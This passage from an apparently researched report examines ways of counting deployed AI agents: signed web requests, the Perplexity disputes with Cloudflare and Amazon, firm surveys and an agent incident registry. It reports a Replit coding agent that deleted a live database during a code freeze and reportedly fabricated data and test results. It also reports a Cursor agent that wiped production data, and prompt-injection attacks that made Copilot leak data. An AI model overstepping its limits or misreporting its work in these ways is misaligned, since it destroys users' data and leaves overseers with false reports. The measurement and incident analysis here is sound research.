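If the agent left out the optional parts, anyone who saw the headers could reuse them for any page on the supplier's site until they expired. Meunier and Major recommend that they expire within 24 hours. The signature also doesn't cover the body of a request, which carries the contents of an order form, unless the agent adds and signs a code calculated from those contents. Without that code, the signature can't show whether the agent ordered 20 kettles or 200.

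The draft has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The retailer can remove the key from its directory, but websites may keep accepting it until their stored copies expire.

### The state of the standard

A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, issued this draft in September 2026. It expires on March 5, 2027, and the group can change or replace it before then. The general method for signing web requests is already a published standard, so the group is working out how bots should use it.

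Some companies adopted the scheme before the working group took it up. In its original proposal, Cloudflare quoted an OpenAI engineer who said OpenAI signed every request from Operator, its browser agent at the time. Cloudflare offered to verify such signatures for the websites it protects. Neither the proposal nor the new draft gives the number of agent operators that sign requests or the number of websites that check the signatures.

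Meunier and Major report that some operators still send an earlier form of the `Signature-Agent` header. A researcher counting signed requests would have to recognise both forms, or an operator's software update could look like a change in the number of agents.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at the stated address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. A fraudster could register a new web address, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. An operator with a bad reputation could do the same to start afresh. The scheme is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them on the next visit.

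What the supplier learns depends on whose key the agent uses. The retailer's own key would identify the retailer, but if the retailer used a commercial assistant, the signature might identify only the assistant's maker, which could have millions of customers. Neither signature would show which of the retailer's 30 shops the agent was buying for, how independently it worked or whether a buyer had approved the order. The agent could add a signed header stating its purpose, but the signature would prove only that the signer had made the statement.

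A signature doesn't show that an AI model was involved. Meunier and Major use "agent" for any program that can send correctly signed web requests, which includes search crawlers and short scripts. One request can also carry two signatures, for example if an agent uses a browser that another company runs in the cloud. Adding up each signer's requests would count that request twice.

Signatures would, however, help a regulator remove the duplicates that fingerprints leave in its totals. If the kettle agent signed its requests to six suppliers, the retailer's address would appear in all six logs, so the regulator could count the retailer once without following any individual. The regulator would be counting operators, though, and each operator might run one agent or ten thousand.

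### Richer identifiers and the risk of tracking

The identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, with their linked agent cards, would reveal much more. A supplier could use the permissions on the card to refuse agents with no spending limit, and a regulator could use the model's name to find other agents built on a faulty model. Web Bot Auth provides only an address and a key, although Meunier and Major refer to a separate draft for a registry and a "signature agent card". A signature on such a card would show who published its details, but someone would still have to check that they were true.

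Each detail added to an agent's identifier makes it easier to single out the person behind the agent. Suppose an assistant has a million users and its maker signs all their requests with one key. A website knows only that a visitor is one of the million. If the identifier also names a model that 20% of them use, 200,000 people remain. If it lists a set of tools that one in 100 of those people have, 2,000 remain, and if it includes permission settings that one in 200 of those share, ten remain. Adding a number for the particular agent leaves one person, whom every website could recognise on each visit.

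Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to an individual would allow tracking, and advise operators to avoid long-lived, globally unique key identifiers where possible. But changing keys doesn't prevent the tracking of someone who keeps the same web address, because the standard uses the address to recognise an operator after its keys change.

This makes signing awkward for self-hosted agents. The maker of an open-source agent can't put the same private key in every copy, because anyone could extract it and sign as the maker. The maker could run a signing service, but would then learn something about where its users' agents go. Otherwise each user needs a separate key and web address, which would identify a private individual almost as a personal ID number does. Many of the agents that providers and scanners already miss will probably stay unsigned.

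### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around websites' blocks. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's named crawlers, Perplexity switched to one posing as Chrome on a Mac. Cloudflare had set up new websites that barred all bots in robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch. Perplexity's search service still gave detailed answers when Cloudflare asked about these sites. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

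Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused crawling with fetching a page to answer a user's question. It also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed traffic to it that came from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for other firms' software.

Cloudflare's test is good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages from sites that had barred bots, since hardly anyone else knew those sites existed. It is weaker evidence of how much disguised traffic on other websites came from Perplexity. Signatures could have confirmed which requests Perplexity acknowledged, but they would not have settled how much of the disguised traffic was Perplexity's, because the disputed requests were disguised as Chrome traffic and would have carried no signature.

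### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerned Comet, a Perplexity browser with a built-in agent that the courts call the Assistant. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), written by Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's version of events. In 2024, Perplexity bought goods for its users through Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed the Assistant working inside customers' accounts while Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to declare the agent, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the agent, but within 24 hours a new version of Comet got around the block.

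These are one side's allegations, and using Chrome's name does not by itself prove an intent to hide. Meunier and Major note that an agent may present itself as Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on, so that pages display properly. But a user-agent string can list several names, as Cloudflare points out, so an agent can name both the browser and itself. According to Ropes & Gray, a law firm, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

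Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before the case is decided. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the Assistant, even if its customers had. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* explains that the order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to delete the customer data they had collected there. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

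On August 4, a panel of that court vacated the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for a product, the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon.

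The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person and treated the Assistant as a tool, however advanced. They concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon with the tool's help. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under the CFAA, or under the Californian law, which also focuses on the person who accesses a computer or causes the access. The judges added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and that courts should resolve ambiguities in a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

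News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents American publishers, had argued that Perplexity itself operated the agent, because the agent relied on Perplexity's servers and sent information back to them. This reasonably describes who chooses each click. But the court gave more weight to which computer connected to Amazon, so we can't infer much from its decision about how autonomous the Assistant is.

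### How narrow the ruling is

The panel decided only what "access" means under two laws, based on the evidence so far. It said, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against its users, and the ruling leaves open claims against Perplexity under other laws, such as those on contracts and civil wrongs. The panel did not decide whether an agent has a general duty to identify itself.

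Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for a company whose own servers connect to the website. ChatGPT Agent, for example, runs on OpenAI's machines. The panel distinguished Facebook v. Power Ventures, an earlier case in which the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

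Wilson Sonsini advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites the agents use. The ruling about hacking may make agents harder to count, because companies that follow this advice will move agents from their own clouds onto users' computers, where Fayolle and colleagues found them harder to recognise.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, as Yona reports. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, arguing that the ruling left great uncertainty about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court rejected the request on September 10, leaving the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.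 The panel had already sent the case back to the district court for further proceedings.

### Why websites want names and agents withhold them

Amazon's best argument is about safety inside customers' accounts, where an agent can see addresses and order histories and spend money. Kaba cites reports that attackers could use hidden instructions to trick Comet into handing over data. A retailer that can recognise an agent can suspend it when someone discovers such a flaw, or limit it to low-risk tasks. Amazon also says that if the agent had identified itself, the company would have avoided the cost of repeatedly tracing and blocking it.

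Publishers have a different reason to tell people from software. Advertisers pay to reach human readers, and a link to a shop earns a commission only if a person follows it and buys something. The News/Media Alliance argues that publishers also need to control access to sell subscriptions and license their articles to AI companies. If a bot can log in with a subscriber's password, its maker has less reason to buy a licence.

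Perplexity told the appeals court that an agent shopping for a user acts no differently from a person with a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). It also accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition and "bombard" users with advertisements, as *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which does not compare prices across other shops.

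The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) jointly with Mozilla and others. The brief makes the broader case for users, arguing that a website that could use hacking law against any tool it disliked might forbid password managers, screen readers and price-comparison services. It cites an estimate that weakening airfare comparison services cost American consumers $7.3 billion a year.

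Journalists and researchers sometimes need to study websites without being recognised. In 2016, ProPublica wrote a program that imitated a non-Prime Amazon customer, and found that Amazon's price rankings hid the best deals from many shoppers. If the program had been identifiable, Amazon could have shown it different results. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) warns that Amazon's reading of the law would expose people who do such work to civil and criminal penalties.

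The websites' case is strongest when agents log in and spend money, and much weaker when they only read public pages. Even News/Media Alliance accepts that viewing pages without logging in would not by itself break the CFAA. But identifying an agent is separate from permitting it, since a website could know that a visitor is an agent and still let it in.

Websites often use an agent's identification to refuse it access. Amazon said that a user-agent string would let it block Perplexity's Assistant, according to SCC Online (2026). About a fifth of the popular websites that Chen and colleagues tested refused a visitor because of its AI name. Other sites may charge for access. An assistant marketed as able to shop anywhere becomes less valuable each time a shop turns it away, so its maker has a strong reason not to declare it. Better cryptography doesn't change that incentive. Makers would have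 more reason to declare their agents if declared agents were promised access on reasonable terms, provided that undeclared agents couldn't get the same access anyway.

### What a count of signed requests would measure

Operators will sign when they gain from it. Suppose agents make 10,000 visits to a group of websites each month, and 500 of those visits are signed. If the websites start offering faster service to signed agents, signed visits might rise to 4,000 while the total stays at 10,000. A regulator who watched only signatures would wrongly conclude that agent visits had increased eightfold. If the websites started charging signed agents, signed visits could fall even if the total didn't change.

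Signatures make it hard to impersonate a well-known operator, but they don't prevent other tricks. Someone could inflate the count by signing requests from simple scripts and spreading them over many new web addresses, or hide an agent by leaving out the signature.

A regulator can't get the missing number from unsigned visits. Most requests on the web carry no signature, and Meunier and Major state that a website can't infer anything from this about the sender, who may be a person, a bot or an agent. A regulator could use signed requests to find willing operators and ask them how many agents they run, but would need other evidence about the rest.

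## Surveys of firms and developers

A survey can reveal agents that don't sign anything and leave no public trace. If the retailer ran its kettle agent on an open-weight model in the back office, a purchasing manager could still report it. The answer would depend on what the manager knew and was willing to admit, and on how the survey defined "agent".

### What builders reported about their agents

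*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams, both conducted between April and November 2025. The survey received 306 valid responses, and the paper's main results are based on 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot.

Sixty respondents reported how many steps their deployed agent takes before a person intervenes. Of these, 68% said at most ten, and 47% said fewer than five. The agents worked in 26 fields. Of the 69 systems with a stated field, 48% served technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services, and some served more than one.

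The interviews help explain the low step counts. In 16 of the 20 cases, the team had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One software agent used in insurance always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect live systems.

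An agent that takes few steps or works in short turns can still cause harm. Respondents may also have counted steps differently. For example, a retailer might count "compare prices" as one step, although it involves a dozen tool calls.

Pan and colleagues found that agents did more without human involvement when the sample included prototypes and research systems. They conclude that teams deliberately restrict autonomy when they deploy an agent. Alternatively, cautious designs may be more likely to reach deployment. Surveying each team only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

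### How recruitment shaped the answers

Pan and colleagues advertised the survey at a summit on agents, a meetup on agents in production and an online course about building them, and on LinkedIn, Discord and X. These are good places to find engineers who know how their agent works, but not shopkeepers who bought a ready-made agent or firms that forbid their staff to discuss their systems. For the interviews, the researchers started with large technology companies in their professional network and expanded from there. Some of the researchers work at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, so their contacts may have contributed to the large share of finance.

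It is hard to tell whether the choice of participants makes the 68% too high or too low. Conference-goers may be bolder than other builders, but companies that agree to talk may be more careful than those that refuse. For example, if half of all deployed agents belonged to careful firms, where 80% of agents stop within ten steps, and half to other firms, where 40% do, the true share would be 60%. If the careful firms were three times as likely to answer, the survey would show 70%.

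All the questions were optional, which reduced the numbers further. Only 111 of the 306 respondents said what stage their system had reached, so the researchers probably had to leave out some deployed agents. Even if the 60 answers about steps had come from a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 79%. Each system also counts once, whether it has a few hundred users or a million, so the 68% is a share of systems, not of the work agents do. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

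### Official surveys that ask about AI

Government statisticians start from a defined population. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers nonfarm employers with receipts of at least $1,000. The bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and asks each to respond once every 12 weeks for a year (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026).

Until October 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms about the previous two weeks: "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" In November, it replaced "producing goods or services" with "any of its business functions". The share of firms reporting AI use jumped from about 10% to 17% because they could now count AI used in marketing, administration or finance, as the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains. With the new wording,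 the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

This question doesn't distinguish agents from other AI. A retailer that used a chatbot to write adverts and one whose agent bought all its stock would both answer "yes". The old version of the question listed "virtual agents" among its examples, but that term usually means automated customer-service chat.

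Eurostat coordinates the main European survey across 32 countries. The survey lists eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and natural language generation, and asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use any of them for any purpose. The answers don't show which firms run agents. A retailer with an AI agent might tick natural language generation, but so would a firm that only uses AI to draft adverts.

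The St. Louis Fed economists used the European data to predict the American survey's result once it asked about every business function. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. From this relationship and the American production figure for early 2025, they predicted a rate of 34%, twice what firms reported when asked the new question. They suggest that respondents recall more uses when given a list of specific technologies than when asked a single general question. If wording can affect answers about AI that much, questions about agents probably need even more care, because the term is newer and vaguer.

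### The Bank of England's question about agents

Two British financial regulators, the Bank of England and the FCA, ask firms about agents in their survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth of its kind. Participation was voluntary, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full version, which included the detailed questions about agents.

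Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Firms could report more than one kind:

| What the agent does | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supports a person's decision | 80% |
| Carries out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acts with conditional autonomy, needing a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Starts and carries out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

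The 2% represents about two firms. The 80% counts decision support as the work of an agent. Without decision support, the share would be between 46% and 70%, depending on how much the other three groups overlap. The 80% also leaves out 91 firms that didn't complete the full survey. If none of them had agents, the share among all 196 firms would be 43%.

No more than 9% of firms used or planned to use agents for any one of the sensitive activities in the survey, such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. The survey complements AISI's count of payment servers in public registries because it covers regulated firms whose private tools never appear in those registries.

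Other surveys of financial firms give very different numbers. CIO Dive cites a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. That amounts to 58% of all the firms, compared with the regulators' 2%. But if the Alliance counted any freedom to act as autonomy, its figure should be compared with the British range of 46% to 70%, which includes it. In a global survey, about 21% of financial firms had taken agents beyond the pilot stage, according to Burges Salmon. The reported share of financial firms with agents is therefore 80%, 62% or 21%, depending on the survey.

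### Trying a chatbot and adopting an agent

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) shows that a general question about AI use can be a poor guide to how many people use agents. In February and March 2026, its researchers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists. When asked, "Have you previously used genAI models to aid your research process?", 81% said yes. Only 20% regularly used a coding assistant "integrated into your command line", such as Claude Code or Codex, according to a second question whose answers the researchers checked with a follow-up.

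Part of the gap arises because the first question covers anyone who has ever tried an AI model, while the second requires use more than once a week. A researcher who ran Claude Code once a month would count in the 81% but not in the 20%. The agent question also leaves out people who used agents only through general desktop apps, because such apps were new or not yet available when the question was written. The two rates therefore can't be used interchangeably, and the survey doesn't establish that 61% of these researchers used chatbots and no agents.

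The 20% also depends on who was in the sample. Regular use ranged from 39% of economists to 4% of education researchers, so a sample with more economists would have given a higher figure. Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered access to paid Claude accounts and expects its respondents to be heavier users of AI than people who didn't reply. This way of recruiting may help explain why 86% of the coding-agent users reported using Claude Code.

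### What the person filling in the form may not know

A firm's answer usually comes from one person, who may not know what colleagues have installed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports results from the Census Bureau's AI supplement, a set of extra questions that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. In that survey, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. At least 5% of firms therefore had staff using AI that the firm did not count as its own use.

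A firm's survey answer covers only the AI use that the respondent knows about, so it misses a coding agent that a programmer has put on a work laptop without telling anyone. Such unreported use exists, but subtracting the firm figure from the worker figure doesn't measure it. For about two years, surveys of American workers found that 35% to 40% used AI on the job, while the Census Bureau's figure for firms was 5% to 7%. The St. Louis Fed economists attribute most of that gap to the Census Bureau's narrow question about production, not to workers hiding their use.

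Surveys can also miss agents that suppliers build into their products. Outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that British financial firms rated as highly important. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of the regulators' survey, reports that only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier. A supplier could add an agent to its accounting software in a routine update, and the customer might still answer "no" when asked whether it uses agents.

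A single answer also shows little about how widely a large firm uses agents. A bank with 50,000 employees can truthfully answer "yes" if one department uses one agent. Statisticians sometimes weight answers by employment, which raises the Census Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%. But the 32% counts everyone who works at a firm that uses AI, including those who don't use it themselves.

About 117,000 businesses responded to the Census supplement, a response rate of around 10%. Weighting can correct for having too few small builders, for example, among the respondents, but not for AI users being more likely to answer a survey about AI. If 18% of respondents use AI but only 9% of the other firms do, the true rate is about 10%. A large sample reduces random error but not this bias.

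Firms may also have reasons to distort their answers. A startup seeking investment has an interest in calling an ordinary script an agent. A bank answering its own regulator has reason to understate its agents' autonomy, because admitting that an agent acts without approval might bring an inspection. The finding that only 2% of firms have broadly autonomous agents therefore deserves some caution, although there is no direct evidence that firms underreported them. Confidentiality makes it safer for firms to answer candidly. Pan and colleagues kept their cases anonymous and merged similar ones, which protected the companies but also stops outsiders from checking what they said.

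### Comparing answers with records

Payment records offer one check on survey results. Ramp, which provides company cards and spending software, can see which of its customers pay for AI. Its *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (January 2026) puts the share at 46.6%, more than twice the official rate. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, and companies that choose modern spending software may well be quicker to buy AI. Payment records also miss free tools, include subscriptions that nobody uses, and don't show whether a company bought a chatbot or an agent.

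Survey results can also be checked against public code. In Anthropic's survey, about 17% of respondents used Claude Code (86% of the 20% who used coding agents). *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* estimates adoption among economists and social scientists at up to 3.4%, based on publicly visible users. Both figures could be accurate for the people they cover, because Anthropic's respondents were unusually interested in AI and many researchers keep their code private.

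Neither comparison checks a firm's or a person's answers against their own records, so neither can distinguish false answers from differences in who was counted. A regulator could make that check by choosing respondents at random and inspecting their bills, software lists and agent logs. Suppose 18% of firms reported using agents, and inspectors found agents at one in ten of the inspected firms that had said no. If all the "yes" answers were correct, the true share would be about 26%.

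### Measuring groups from a firm's own records

Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, proposes that firms measure their staff's use of AI from records their systems already produce. The method combines a log of each session with a list of everyone who has access. The list includes people who never open the tool and so do not appear in the log. It therefore shows how many people could use the tool, a denominator that most records of agent use lack.

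The method sorts users into five stages. *Notice* covers people who have access to the tool but haven't used it, and *Attempt* begins with the first use. *Navigate* requires activity in at least three different weeks. *Transform* requires six active weeks, at least 60% of sessions with 12 or more turns, and a task success rate of at least 55%. *Embed* keeps those requirements and adds use in at least 90% of the weeks since the person started. Young describes all these thresholds as proposals that nobody has yet tested against real outcomes.

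The results describe groups, such as a team or a department, never individuals. Young argues that scoring each employee would turn the method into surveillance and damage the trust that honest data depend on. The software withholds results for groups of fewer than 50 people, but it still has to assign each person a stage before it can total the group, so the protection depends on who can open the underlying records.

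Young tested the method on six invented groups of 167 users each. In two of them, at least 98% of people used the tool repeatedly, so a count of active users or a yes-or-no survey would have made the two look alike. The method placed 25.1% of one group in the last two stages, and nobody from the other. But Young designed the thresholds and the invented groups together, and acknowledges that the test shows only that the software can separate the patterns it was built to separate.

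The method's main problem with agents is that it assumes a person starts each interaction. Suppose the retailer's buyers start the kettle agent by hand 40 times in January. In March, they put it on a schedule, and it runs 900 times a month. Sessions started by a person fall to zero. An analyst using the method would conclude that people had abandoned the tool and recommend getting them to use it again, when the retailer had just handed over the whole job to it. Young considers this a limit of the method and says that fully delegated work needs a different instrument.

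Recording what happened to the agent's work would partly solve this problem. Young lists five outcomes: the agent finished without review, a person reviewed and accepted the result, a person overrode it, the agent passed the task to a person, or someone abandoned it. Falling review rates could then show that staff had stopped checking, which the current method would count as success. Young has not built this, partly because many systems don't record whether a person later replaced the agent's answer.

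Employees can also game the measure. A team with a target for AI use could start sessions it didn't need and stretch them past 12 turns. Sustained use with real task success is harder to fake than log-in counts, but Young expects the scores to become less reliable if managers use them as targets.

### What only the deployer can report

Some facts about an agent, such as why a firm runs it, are in no outsider's records. A provider might see the same agent reading invoices whatever the firm's reason for using it. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 80% of the builders who gave their reasons wanted higher productivity, 72% wanted to reduce the hours people spent on a task, and only 12% wanted to reduce risk.

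Surveys can show what people do after an agent stops. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that recommends fixes for software failures. Engineers then carry out the fixes themselves, and the provider's log may not record that step. Surveys can also expose weak oversight. In the Bank of England survey, 94% of firms had a company-wide AI policy or standard, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

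A survey with a defined population also records firms that have no agents. Logs and scans include only the agents they detect, so they can't show whether a firm that doesn't appear has no agents or has hidden them. If regulators made their survey compulsory for every bank, they could at least calculate the share of banks that reported an agent and identify the banks that hadn't replied.

Firms can also report their plans. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of American businesses in early 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and actual use matched that by the end of June. The forecast was about AI in general, and one accurate forecast doesn't prove that firms could predict their use of agents as well.

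A regulator could improve on all these surveys by asking about particular agents instead of the firm as a whole. The retailer could say what the kettle agent is allowed to buy, the largest payment it can make without approval, and how many of its last 100 orders a buyer changed or cancelled. An inspector could check those answers against the retailer's settings and order records, but could not check a general statement about autonomy that way.

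## Incident reports

When a firm's agent fails, some facts that the firm would leave out of a survey become public through a customer complaint, a security researcher's report of a flaw, or a court filing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of such events, disclosed between 2022 and September 5, 2026. The paper declares a conflict of interest because its authors' employer sells agent-security products.

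### How an event gets into the registry

A record covers one event, one attack campaign or one distinct vulnerability, however many people it affected. The deletion of one firm's database counts as one record, and so does a malware campaign with thousands of victims.

For a record to qualify, an AI system must have taken an action, been attacked, produced output that a person acted on, or undergone a security test. The registry also has 44 records about autonomous physical machines that don't use generative AI. It leaves out deepfakes, disputes over training data, and most cases in which a chatbot only said something harmful.

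Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including older incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates, which fell to 487 after they merged duplicates. Each record needed a source that the researchers could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation from it. They set aside another 52 leads that had no such source.

One person labelled the records, and a second checked every label. The second person could see the first one's choices, so the check doesn't show how often two people labelling independently would agree. The labels cover how the event became public, whether anyone suffered real harm, who or what acted, and how autonomous the system was.

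| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| A system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Someone disclosed a vulnerability in a product | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

People looking for flaws supplied 285 of the 487 records, and only five of those involved real harm. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry lists this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

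The 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted are the closest match to software agents. Of these, 81 (24%) involved real harm. That percentage depends heavily on which sources are counted. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The same problem affects the figures on autonomy. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about assistants, which don't take charge of a continuing task. This gap mostly reflects which products researchers had been testing. Disclosures and demonstrations made up 76 of the 83 records about assistants but 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems. Among the remaining records, harm occurred in six of the seven about assistants and 30 of the 33 about fully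 autonomous systems.

The registry gives better evidence about how agents fail. It sorts records into 12 settings, such as coding agents, browser agents and MCP servers, and includes cases where agents ran destructive commands or published text nobody had asked them to publish. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. The tests cover only three of the 12 settings, and in every test an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. A developer who relied only on these tests would not test for the 92 failures in the registry that involved no attacker.

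### Equal counts, unequal risks

Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry samples public disclosures, not running agents, so its counts can't show how common agents or failures are. On the *Agent Incident Registry*, the public website for the records, Enkrypt AI also says that the counts reflect who publishes disclosures rather than who gets attacked.

Suppose retailers run 100,000 agents and law firms run 1,000, and each group has 20 publicly reported agent incidents in a year. The counts are equal, but law firms have 200 reported incidents per 10,000 agents, a hundred times the retailers' rate of 2 per 10,000.

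Even a regulator who knew the number of agents could not reliably compare the two sectors' failure rates, because the sectors may disclose different shares of their failures. If one in 50 retail failures becomes public, retailers had 1,000 failures, or 100 per 10,000 agents. If half of the law firms' failures become public, they had 40, or 400 per 10,000 agents. The law firms' agents would then be four times as likely to fail as the retailers', not a hundred times. The registry contains neither the number of agents nor the share of failures that are reported.

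### What the Replit record reveals

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a customer's live database. The customer had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes. The *Replit* entry in the AI Incident Database, an older public catalogue, adds that the agent reportedly fabricated data and test results.

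These accounts show what the agent could do and how it was supervised. It could run commands that destroyed live data. Kumar and colleagues classify it as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each, though within a task the user had given it. Replit's chief executive wrote, in a post quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, the one customers rely on. Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically. The human check had consisted of written instructions, which no technical barrier enforced.

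Other facts are harder to establish. The AI Incident Database's headline describes the agent as "LLM-driven" without naming the model. Kumar and colleagues list the level of tool access as unknown for all 487 records, and the sources for 390 don't show whether a safeguard worked. The Replit reports can't show how many other customers' agents had the same access, or how often agents worked on live databases without damaging them.

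More detail is available about a similar case in April 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which serves car-rental businesses. The agent was working on a test environment but used an access token with very broad permissions. According to an article in the database, PocketOS's founder accepted that keeping a production key on a company computer had been a mistake, but blamed the suppliers for lacking the safeguards they advertised. A detailed report can identify the tool and model a company used even when the cause is still disputed.

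### What the law requires companies to report

The EU and California both require certain companies to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the California law. In the EU text, "provider" usually means the company that puts the AI system on the market, which may not be the company that made the model.

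| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware | 15 days after discovery |
| Urgent deadline | 10 days for a death; two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
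| Recipient | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| What becomes public | Article 73 does not provide for publication | A yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 |
| Start date | August 2, 2026, but the main high-risk rules start later | January 1, 2026 |

The EU threshold covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined. Providers must report as soon as they establish that the AI system caused or probably caused the incident, so the 15 days are a maximum. They can file an incomplete report and complete it later.

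California's threshold is much higher for most kinds of harm. A "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also includes death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by someone stealing or tampering with its files. Even if no one is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

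Every developer above the law's computing threshold must report critical safety incidents. Members of the public can also report them, through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. CalMatters (2025) reports criticism that the law targets only companies with $500 million in annual revenue, but that limit applies only to some of the law's other duties.

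Neither law would have required a report about Replit's deleted database, even if both had been fully in force. Coding help is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the damage was far below California's thresholds. The kettle agent's mistake with the pottery order would also go unreported.

### How the EU's 2026 amendment affects the dates

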